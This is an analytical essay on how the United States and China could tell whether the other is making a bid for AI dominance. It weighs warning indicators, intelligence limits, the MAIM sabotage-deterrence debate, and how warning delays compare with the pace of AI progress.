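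The release pause alone would suit a bidder very well, since the company would keep its unreleased models to itself. The other two measures restrict Anthropic itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each week of delay shortened that lead by a week, Anthropic was giving up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were also moving to safety work. A company racing for permanent dominance would need those people for other work.

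The real sacrifice may be much smaller. Research on a smaller scale was to continue during the 14-day delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. After the 14 days, the company can use its new model for AI research while the public still doesn't have it.

The reasons for the delay are ambiguous too. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the usual interpretation in its title. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve both the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security guarding its weights. A company bidding for dominance would also want better security before training its most important model. Readers in Beijing could therefore accept everything Amodei wrote and still suspect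 a bid, though they would have to explain why a bidder would announce the delay and urge Congress to regulate the industry.

Foreign analysts would also have to take the company's word that it was observing the 14-day wait. After an earlier, temporary slowdown, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Foreign analysts have even more reason to want this than Adler does. They can't tell from a satellite picture whether a laboratory has postponed a training run, because other research will keep the chips busy. To confirm the wait, they would need evaluators inside the laboratory whom both sides trust.

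The safety explanation for the pause in releases is a little easier to check because Anthropic gave a condition for ending the pause. The explanation will gain support if the company announces that its filters are good enough and then releases the models, but it will look doubtful if the filters improve and the models stay internal for another year.

DeepSeek usually releases its models openly, so US officials would have more reason to be surprised if it stopped releasing its best ones. But the company might have learned from the Americans that such models are hard to control. Officials who accept safety as a reason for Anthropic's caution should at least consider that DeepSeek could have the same reason.

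Mills reports a suggestion that companies could keep their best models internal and sell products built with them, for business, science or mathematics. That would make this indicator harder to use. A laboratory might spend 80% of its compute internally and earn more than ever, because it was using that compute to design medicines or write software for sale. Heavy internal use would then no longer mean that a company was giving up customers.

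### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can estimate a company's compute quite well. Epoch AI uses companies' spending and disclosed power figures, sales of different chips, and its own analysis of data centres. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, an estimate based on electricity gave the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, close to the 1.64 million from an estimate based on spending.

The capacity and spending figures did disagree for Anthropic. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic had reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute. Epoch suggests several possible reasons, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the comparison. Epoch's final estimate for Anthropic runs from 842,000 to 1.7 million H100s, a spread more than three times the 250,000 chips that the imaginary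 laboratory moved.

A data centre's size can rule out some kinds of project. In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and found that Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. An American analyst who saw a single new building in Inner Mongolia could therefore be fairly confident that it did not contain a project on the scale of the largest American ones.

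But even an analyst who knew Horinger's exact capacity could not tell whether the chips were answering questions for a bank or training a model for the army. Knowing the owner would not settle it either. SpaceX has its own AI developer, SpaceXAI, but also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Satellite pictures can show the roof and the cooling equipment, but not the tenant. Epoch attributes a huge Amazon campus in Indiana mainly to Anthropic because the press has widely reported that Amazon built it for that company.

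A laboratory can also change how it uses a data centre faster than it can change the building. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent years developing software that assigns its work to different kinds of chips across several cloud companies. A laboratory could use a data centre to serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments overnight without moving any machines. The same flexibility keeps costs down, so buying or building such software would not be suspicious.

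National totals are an even vaguer sign. Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced frontier developers, all of them American, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to other work, such as choosing advertisements. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is surging ahead and activates plans for sabotage, when China is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. More accurate counting would not prevent this mistake, because Washington would be wrong about the chips' purpose rather than their number.

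The people who know how a laboratory uses its chips include its staff, its accountants and sometimes its cloud suppliers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and its compute needs. The company now plans to lease its own data centres, which would reduce what these competitors, and any foreign spies among their staff, can learn.

For now, some of the best evidence is public. Anthropic had to describe its compute spending to investors, and MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Each government can learn something about how the other country's laboratories spend their money without stealing anything. These accounts arrive months late and don't show what an AI agent was researching on a particular day. But if a company lost most of its customers, its revenue would usually show the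 loss. To hide it, a government would have to persuade the company to mislead its shareholders or stop reporting to them.

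## Which signs would be hard to explain without a bid?

Laboratories that have no part in a bid also guard their buildings, delay releases and run busy data centres. For stronger evidence, an analyst has to look for actions a government would be unlikely to take unless it were seeking dominance. Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem since the Cold War: how one state can learn another's intentions when the other may be lying.

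### Signals and indices

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) explains that signals take little effort to send, so a dishonest state can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are hard to fake, either because faking them would take too much effort or because they are too much a part of what the state is. Saying "I speak French" is a signal, while chatting with a Parisian in French for an hour is an index. A president's promise to share the benefits of AI is a signal. A data centre's power supply is an index of how much computing it can do, but not of what the computing is for.

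Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices. If Washington knew that Beijing judged it by how often American laboratories released models, it could encourage the laboratories to keep releasing their second-best models.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a message is believable when sending it would be costly for a state that is lying, whatever it costs an honest one. Similarly, the likelihood ratio for a warning sign depends on how much more likely the sign is with a bid for dominance than without one.

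A government making a secret bid wants to hide it, so this theory is more useful for working out how a state could prove its innocence. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts. An analyst can therefore watch for steps that an innocent state would take and a bidder would not, and become more suspicious if the state never takes them.

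Yoder gives several reasons not to become too suspicious. Even a peaceful state may refuse to take cooperative steps, because they often leave it more exposed. A rising state that is still weak has good reason to cooperate whatever it plans to do later. It can also be unclear which issue an action concerns. When a Chinese company gives away a model, an American analyst cannot easily tell whether this reflects China's attitude to dominance or the company's interest in market share.

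### Telling military AI from civilian AI

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so inspectors would need to look very closely to tell them apart. But AI is also used throughout the economy and most of the armed forces, so close inspection would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A reactor can serve a power company or a bomb programme, but inspecting one reveals little about the country's tanks or its car industry.

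They expect AI to make other technologies harder to classify too. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could look like an automated cargo ship. An army could retrain farm-drone software to find targets, perhaps within hours.

Governments can also make the difference clearer, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos in remote places to survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel to carry heavier loads. Observers could now tell them apart by satellite, even though the two technologies were still fundamentally similar. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military AI running on isolated networks with its own hardware might be similarly recognisable.

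Every major power will have military AI, and most of it will be for ordinary purposes such as supply and air defence. To identify a bid, an analyst would therefore need to find a military use of AI that makes little sense without one. Vaynman and Volpe assume that commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs fairly public. That was reasonable in 2025, but it looks weaker now that American laboratories are keeping their strongest models to themselves.

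### AI aimed at a rival's nuclear forces

A state that wanted a strategic monopoly over a nuclear-armed rival would need either a nearly perfect defence against retaliation or, as Fearon explains in his chapter on nuclear deterrence, a strike that found every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried store of weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the hopes for both, which include cyberattacks that completely disable retaliation and robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon thinks the effects of a cyberattack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to send missiles or overthrow the rival's government.

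If a government put a frontier laboratory's best models, staff and compute to work on these tasks, a rival should take it very seriously, because commerce, theft, safety and domestic politics are not reasons to track another country's submarines. This indicator also has better support in the literature than the other four considered here. The sources describe what a dominant state could do, though, and what an analyst might see beforehand is a short inference from that.

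The main objection is that great powers already hunt submarines and build missile defences, and will naturally use AI for both. A state that fears a first strike will even practise finding submarines to learn whether its own are safe. Analysts can therefore look at whose weapons the work affects. Decoys, better hiding places and command systems cut off from outside networks protect a state's own deterrent without weakening anyone else's. Scale also helps, as it should have with Iraq's aluminium tubes. A shield designed to stop everything China or the United States could fire is harder to explain without a bid than one with enough interceptors for a few North Korean missiles.

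Preparations to survive retaliation are weaker evidence. A country that expects to be attacked has at least as much reason to build shelters, stockpile food and protect its factories as one that plans to attack. This was one of the problems with the KGB's use of blood donations and slaughtered livestock as warning signs.

A bidder might also do none of this. Sytsma's simulated leaders became dominant through economic growth, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of winning through extremely persuasive AI. It also predicts that a national project would automate AI development before work on the other technologies that would give the project a decisive advantage, so the most telling sign could appear late.

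### Giving up revenue for no stated reason

The idea of sunk costs suggests that a long sacrifice of revenue is a sign of a bid. If a company turns customers away for a year, and neither a chip shortage nor safety concerns explain it, the company may be giving up the revenue to gain a strategic advantage for the state. Most shareholders would object to the lost sales, but a government that expected to dominate the world would consider them trivial.

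Outsiders would find it hard to establish that a company is "neither short of chips nor worried about safety", and a company with a real safety problem might keep it quiet. Investors may also accept the loss if they think AI that improves AI will bring in far more later.

This indicator also needs adjusting for China. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights and sell access at prices meant to undercut American companies. They give up revenue by sharing their models rather than withholding them. Remler, like the House Homeland Security Committee, fears that these models could make other countries depend on Chinese technology. But an analyst who counts both open release and secrecy as evidence of a bid for dominance can't learn anything from a laboratory's release policy.

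### One command

Suppose one office could give orders to the leading laboratories, decide who gets compute, and direct the military units that use the results. Fear of theft or concern for safety might justify merging the laboratories, but neither would require the same manager to direct missile forces or cyber units. This too is a deduction, though *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) offers some support by contrasting commercial systems with "state-grade" ones. In its scheme, commercial developers answer to customers and regulators and plan around product launches and quarterly earnings, while state-grade projects answer to national command and respond to events abroad. Max has not tested this classification on real projects, but it suggests watching for laboratory milestones that start to follow military exercises rather than product launches. That would be an important change in how the laboratory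 is managed, regardless of who owns it.

A government could set up one command without seeking dominance, most obviously in a war or after a rival's breakthrough. An organisation chart may also exaggerate how much control anyone has. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove barriers between civilian technology and the armed forces, but Remler acknowledges that practical difficulties slow military adoption. It would be better to check whether the office had ever used its power, for example by taking chips from a profitable product and giving them to a military project over the company's objections.

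### Secrets kept from friends

A government worried about theft has reason to hide an AI project from spies, but less reason to hide it from close allies or its own safety inspectors, who already handle secrets. If it hid the project from both allies and inspectors, one explanation would be that they might object to its purpose. No source proposes this indicator for AI, so it is purely a deduction.

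Concealing AI work from allies is weaker evidence of a bid than it sounds. In 1946 the US Congress cut Britain off from American atomic research, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Congress wanted to preserve an American monopoly, but it also feared leaks, which can lead a government to keep secrets from allies even when it isn't seeking dominance. It may also keep secrets from them because they are commercial competitors. Concealment from a government's own safety body is harder to explain without a bid, particularly if the inspectors have clearances and used to have access, though a quarrel between two departments could still be the reason.

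### Refusing a check it used to accept

The last indicator comes most directly from the theory of reassurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival asks for a check that an innocent state could easily accept, such as confirming that a particular building still serves customers, and that 70% of bidders and 10% of other states refuse. A refusal is then seven times as likely from a bidder, and it raises a 5% chance of a bid to about 27%. If the check would instead expose a laboratory's trade secrets, and 95% of bidders and 80% of other states would refuse it, a refusal raises the same 5% only to about 6%. Demanding a very intrusive inspection and treating the refusal as proof of guilt would therefore be a serious mistake.

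An earlier acceptance helps because it shows that the state once found the check's drawbacks acceptable. But since then, the inspectors may have been caught spying, or the information may have become more valuable as the models improved. A government might also cancel a check to retaliate for new sanctions. The refusal is most suspicious if none of this has happened and the state also rejects a substitute that would address its stated complaint.

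### Comparing the signs

The table rates how likely each sign would be if the explanation at the top of the column were true. It also includes three familiar signs for comparison. All the ratings are educated guesses.

| Sign | Dominance bid | Commerce | Theft | Safety or misuse | Hedging | Domestic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long loss of revenue, no safety or supply reason | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
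| Frontier AI aimed at a rival's nuclear forces | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| One command over laboratories, compute and military users | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Concealment from allies and safety bodies | Likely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Refusal of a cheap check accepted before | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
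| Tighter security | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| State influence over laboratories | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Best models kept inside | Likely | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible |

Hedging is the only rival explanation that is never rated "unlikely". Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that states compete because they need security, not because they want to dominate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, similarly says that American advocates of a race argue that the United States must stop an adversary from gaining a decisive military advantage, and do not claim to want hegemony.

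Part of the difficulty is that a bid is defined by what a government is trying to achieve. A government that decides it will be safe only when its rival can never resist it is making a bid, even if it acts out of fear. A hedging government wants to avoid being dominated and would settle for a balance of power. Both may buy the same chips for years, and the difference would show only when the hedging government had enough to protect itself and stopped buying.

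Hedging can also make a good indicator less reliable. Suppose that 60% of bidders aim frontier AI at their rival's nuclear forces, as do 20% of hedgers and 2% of everyone else. If hedgers make up 30% of non-bidders, seeing this sign raises a 5% chance of a bid to about 30%. If the rivalry worsens until hedgers make up 80% of non-bidders, the same sign raises it only to about 16%. An arms race would therefore weaken both governments' best evidence while making them more anxious.

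### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2026

The second table applies these signs to what is publicly known about each country.

| Sign | United States, seen from Beijing | China, seen from Washington | Present in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long loss of revenue | Not visible | Not visible | No |
| AI aimed at a rival's nuclear forces | Worrying pieces, no known link | Worrying pieces, no known link | Unclear |
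| One command | Not visible | Legal powers, but no single project visible | No |
| Concealment from allies and safety bodies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Refusal of an earlier check | No known case | No known case | No |
| Tighter security | Present | Present | Yes |
| State influence over laboratories | Present and growing | Present for years | Yes |
| Best models kept inside | Present | Little sign of it | No |

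Both countries show tighter security and state influence, so neither sign helps an analyst decide which of them is making a bid. Both could be, but if bids are rare, it is much more likely that governments and laboratories are doing these things simply because AI has become valuable.

An analyst in Beijing would start with the American models that companies have kept inside their laboratories. But the companies have given a safety reason for this, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing. Among the nuclear signs, the worrying ones are President Trump's plan for a national missile shield, known as the Golden Dome, and the Anthropic engineers who helped the NSA with cyber operations against China. No public evidence connects the laboratories' best models to the shield or to a disarming strike. The Pentagon's long quarrel with Anthropic is good evidence that the government and the laboratories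 are not under a single command. British and Australian agencies joined the December warning about encryption, so Washington had not concealed everything from them, but whether they received the details is not public.

Seen from Washington, the most striking evidence is in China's laws. A 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services, and Remler concludes that no Chinese company could refuse the Party's request. Developers must also pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public. These powers would make it easy to create a single command, but some are nearly a decade old, and they do not show that anyone has decided to use them for a bid. China's armed forces want "intelligentized warfare", in which AI speeds up decisions, perhaps in a war over Taiwan. Winning such a war would badly harm the United States but would not leave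 it permanently helpless. The concealment indicator hardly works for China, because it has few close allies to hide things from and its safety bodies belong to the state.

Little is known about what the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November require, so neither government can have withdrawn from an easy check under them. Withdrawal will become a useful sign only if the two governments agree on something specific.

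This evidence gives Beijing slightly more reason to suspect an American bid than it gives Washington to suspect a Chinese one, mainly because American laboratories are further ahead and withhold more. Neither country visibly shows any of the five stronger signs. That is mildly reassuring about revenue, which companies report, but it is weak evidence about work on nuclear forces, which both governments would keep secret whether or not they were making a bid.

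Leaders may read the same table differently from their analysts. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how two American administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, such as their impressions from meeting the other side, while intelligence services concentrated on counting weapons. Trump could come home from Shenzhen convinced that he understands Xi while his agencies keep counting Huawei's chips, and neither his impressions nor their counts would be a reliable sign of what China intends.

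Yarhi-Milo also argues that an index persuades only people who share the theory behind it. An official who believes that compute decides everything will see a new data centre as evidence of ambition, but a colleague who thinks factories matter more will not. Officials who already distrust the rival tend to dismiss even reassurances that require sacrifice as tricks or responses to economic trouble. Jervis identified a related tendency to underestimate how much a rival is reacting to one's own actions. Americans alarmed by China's drive to make its own chips could easily forget how much US export controls sped it up.

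### Does the order of events help?

Tighter security after an incident is easy to explain, since almost any laboratory would react that way. Tighter security with no known incident, followed by an unexplained halt in releases, looks more suspicious. A bidder might well secure its laboratory before training the model it was counting on, then keep that model to itself. A company surprised by a dangerous model would be more likely to halt the release first and improve its security afterwards.

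Suppose that both signs appear in 40% of bids and 12% of other cases. Seeing both then raises a 5% chance of a bid to about 15%, if we ignore which came first. Now suppose that the 40% consists of 30% in which security came first and 10% in which the halt did, while the 12% is split evenly. The chance of a bid is then about 21% if security came first and about 8% if the halt did. In this example, the order affects the estimate noticeably, but less than the signs themselves do.

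That advantage exists only if innocent laboratories behave differently from bidders. If innocent laboratories also tightened security first in three-quarters of cases, the order would leave the estimate at 15%. This is quite possible, because a careful company secures its systems before it trains a dangerous model, as Anthropic said it was doing in November.

Outsiders may also learn of events in the wrong order, as anyone who heard about the cryptography pause in November would have. Analysts should record the date of each event separately from the date it was reported, and leave the cause blank if they don't know it.

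A more informative sequence would follow the path described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A laboratory would first assign its AI agents to AI research, as commercial laboratories already do. Months later, without releasing anything, it would assign the improved agents to work on submarine detection, missile interceptors and the factories to build them. A company might have its own reasons for the first step, but it would need a government customer for the second. The analyst could then ask how many interceptors the government had ordered.

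## Could a bid be hidden, or move too fast for warning?

A warning sign, such as frontier AI aimed at a rival's submarines, is useful only if a foreign intelligence service can detect it while its government still has time to respond. MAIM, the proposal that states deter dominance bids by threatening sabotage, depends on both detection and time to respond, so most public debate about whether these conditions hold has been about MAIM.

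### The observability critique

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, argued that the United States and China could not see each other's AI work well enough for MAIM to be safe. Outsiders can most easily watch chips, data centres and total compute, but he thinks these are poor proxies for progress. A better algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning from less data can matter as much, as DeepSeek had shown that January. In his example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a surge. He adds that Beijing might retaliate if Washington responded with sabotage. In his example of a missed bid, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory is using a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

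Arnold also expected progress to come in spurts, so a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood what had happened. The work is dispersed, too. He counted at least a dozen laboratories building frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites, and a foreign service would have to watch them all. He thought China had the easier job, because American laboratories were badly protected and Chinese counterintelligence faced few legal limits.

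His last problem is that close observation requires spying, which can itself cause a crisis. A spy who can tell how near a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its secrets, and the victim can't be sure which the spy came to do.

Arnold called MAIM a necessary starting point and wanted governments to track more kinds of evidence and set clear thresholds for action.

### How the replies fare

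A month later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered Arnold and several other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. That is largely right, since a president who had never heard of MAIM could still misread China's chip purchases. But a government that has already prepared sabotage and promised to use it can go from a misreading to an attack much faster.

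They also argue that a serious project is hard to hide, because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Later research mostly supports them. Of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and estimates that further work would trace all but about a million. It concludes that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in one place would be difficult but can't be ruled out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists several ways to look for such a site, including human sources, power-grid analysis and intercepted communications. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that these methods would have trouble finding well-guarded sites, or training spread over many small ones. But *Detection of dark compute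 via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) points out that using smaller sites means using more of them, and presumably involving more people who might talk.

However, a bidder may not need to hide a building. Both countries have enormous, well-known data centres, and outsiders can't tell what they are computing. The reply gives good reason to think a rival could find the project, but much less reason to think the rival would recognise it as a bid.

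Their claim that laboratories are easy to penetrate matters more, because an insider might know the purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". That was probably fair in September 2025, but it becomes less true each time a laboratory isolates a network or vets its staff, and Arnold thought it applied much less to China. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might not want laboratories to seek the very highest level of protection, so that rivals can keep watching. An American laboratory would then have to leave itself open to Chinese spies, who might do more than watch.

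Other critics object that MAIM gives states no clear line to avoid crossing. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the American research institute MIRI, similarly starts from the principle that a state making a threat must communicate its red line clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs autonomously designing the next generation of AI would plainly cross the line. They add that vague threats can work, since American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

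A laboratory that gives its AI agents a little more of the research each month never reaches a moment as obvious as the blackout when somebody takes down a power grid. Analysts have to infer a gradual change like this from indicators, and even a company that sincerely wanted to stay on the right side of the line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance would not know where it was.

### Denial and deception

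Intelligence services speak of denial when a state keeps information from its rivals, and of deception when it feeds them false information. *Detection of dark compute* describes when a rational state would try to hide a forbidden project. Let q be the probability that others catch it, L its loss if they do, and G its gain if they don't:

hide if q × L < (1 − q) × G

Observers can therefore deter hiding only if q is greater than G / (G + L). If leaders think success would be worth nine times what they would lose by being caught, others need a better than 90% chance of catching them. The states with the most to gain from a bid are the hardest to deter, so moderate surveillance would mainly discourage governments that don't want dominance very much.

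A state could also admit that a project exists but understate its progress. Arnold thinks this would be rational for a government that wanted to avoid sabotage, and that AI could make the disinformation more convincing. It would also be risky, because a rival that caught the lie would wonder what else was false.

Published numbers can mislead foreign observers even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic reportedly considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. An analyst in Beijing who read only the public version would have known roughly the right number but been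 too confident in it.

Delaney describes a subtler possibility, in which a state adds compute and enlarges its training runs so gradually that no single step gives a rival a reason to act. If an analyst raised the alarm only when a laboratory's compute grew by more than 25% in a quarter, a laboratory growing by 20% a quarter would never set it off, yet would have nearly nine times as much compute after three years. The analyst could catch this by comparing each laboratory's compute with its level on a fixed date as well as in the previous quarter. But growth alone doesn't reveal motive, and an alarm sensitive enough to catch a gradual bid would also go off at every successful AI company. Anthropic's compute spending, for example, has been growing about fourfold a year, or 41% a quarter, and customer demand and investment explain that well enough.

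States exaggerate their progress too. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when he had very few that could reach America. The boasts fed American fears of a missile gap. A government might overstate its AI progress to impress voters or frighten a rival, and under MAIM the exaggeration could invite sabotage of a project that barely existed.

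Ignoring boasts about AI would still be a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Nearly everybody had expected slower progress than occurred, above all the superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but anyone who assumed that their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

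### What a six-month delay would miss

A warning can be accurate and still arrive too late. Suppose a spy needs two months to get a reliable report out of a laboratory, analysts need one month to check it, officials need another to accept it, and the government needs two more to choose and prepare a response. The government would then be responding to the laboratory as it was six months earlier, and some governments would take longer.

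How much this matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they had doubled roughly every seven months, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. During a delay of t months, a quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d).

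| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

The best public models in METR's November report had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, meaning they could do three or four days of skilled work unaided. If the trend continued, a government acting on that figure six months later would face models with a horizon of about 86 hours, or more than two weeks of work. The actual delay is longer, because laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. If a company used each model for three months before releasing it, the total delay would be nine months and the horizon would have grown nearly sixfold.

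METR's work at Anthropic shows how slow even a welcome observer can be. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but assessed the models of 15 July, a gap of almost four months, slightly longer than one doubling. It judged that catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

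The estimate was also imprecise. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. A rival that stopped monitoring Anthropic for a year would miss the equivalent of about 16 months of progress at the old rate if the lower figure were right, or three years if the higher one were. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign intelligence service would have had less evidence and no permission to ask questions.

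### Fast and slow forecasts

The METR assessment persuaded some forecasters that warning time was running out. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no clear bottleneck. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, less than a year away.

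If they are right, a government with a six-month warning cycle has time for about two more cycles before the end of 2027.

Other evidence points to slower change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons (here, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time) extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts implied. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of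 the designs useful.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to reach superintelligence in many small steps, becoming superhuman in some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make new products. On this view, no single moment offers anyone absolute power, and a delay in warning would do less harm.

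These views are hard to choose between, partly because forecasts go out of date so quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was quite close to her original guess, although it came from different tasks. Naam is probably right that messy work inside a company is harder than METR's tests. But a low starting point gives little protection if the horizon keeps growing, and Todd's scores are a good reason not to rely on the slow forecasts.

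Warning time also depends on how long the final stage lasts. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, AI research done entirely by AI takes months or years to produce superintelligence, while the critic David Abecassis thinks it might take days or weeks. A government that checks every six months might not learn about a one-month transformation until five months after it ended, but could check four times during a two-year one. Delaney thinks the dangerous cases will mostly leave time to notice. If progress is too slow, rivals can copy it and nobody gains a decisive lead, so a successful bid needs an intermediate pace, probably months to years. This is a good argument, but a few months may not be enough for a slow bureaucracy.

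A government that expects to run out of time will be tempted to act on earlier signs. These signs, such as tighter security, are weaker evidence than work on submarines or interceptors, which would probably come later. Urgency may justify a lower threshold for low-risk responses, but it does not raise the likelihood ratio of a weak sign.

### How spying produces its own evidence

Suppose Washington suspects a Chinese laboratory and sends spies to investigate. The laboratory catches one of them, cuts its outside connections and questions its staff. American analysts can now see less of the laboratory, and they report that its sudden secrecy has made them more suspicious. Washington responds by sending more spies and preparing sabotage. China could do the same to an American laboratory.

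In an invented example, analysts put the chance of a bid at 5%, and a lockdown has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 before the spying starts. If they apply that ratio to each new round of security, their estimate rises to 7%, 11%, 15% and then 21%, which passes a 20% threshold for action. But almost any laboratory would respond to being spied on, so the correct ratio might be 95% divided by 93%, or about 1.02. After four rounds the estimate should be only about 5.4%, and the rest of the increase is a result of their own government's spying.

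The analysts might make this mistake innocently, because agencies keep their operations secret even from colleagues, and nobody may have told them about the captured spy. An agency that wants reliable warnings should make sure that at least one person assessing a rival's security knows what their own side has been doing. Operation RYaN had the same weakness, since the KGB's own activity helped produce some of the operation's warning signs.

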